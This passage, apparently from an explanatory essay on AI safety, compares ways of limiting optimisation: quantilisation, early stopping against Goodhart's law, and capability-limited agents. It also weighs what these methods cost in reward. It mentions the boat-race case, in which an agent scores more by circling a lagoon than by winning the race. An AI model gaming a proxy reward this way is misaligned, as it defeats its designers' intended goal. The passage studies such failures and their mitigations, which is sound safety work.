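Quantilisation is one of several ways to limit optimisation. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* gives a rule for stopping training early, before further gains in the proxy reduce the true reward, and proves regret bounds. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models a proxy that contains limited information about the true reward. A sufficiently capable agent that maximises such a proxy does worse than one that ignores it, but an agent with suitably limited capabilities can do better than one that ignores it.

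All these methods give up some reward when the proxy is accurate. In the boat race, circling in the lagoon scored only about 20% more than winning, so Everitt and colleagues guess that a quantilising agent would have to give up about that much of its score to choose from a large range of winning policies. However, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that quantilisation would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile, because it restricts an agent's planning everywhere, including where the reward is correct.

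Deciding what counts as good enough is also hard, as *MONA* points out. Everitt and colleagues' formula gives the best threshold only if we know an upper limit on the number of corrupt states, and we can't infer that limit from an ordinary reward signal.
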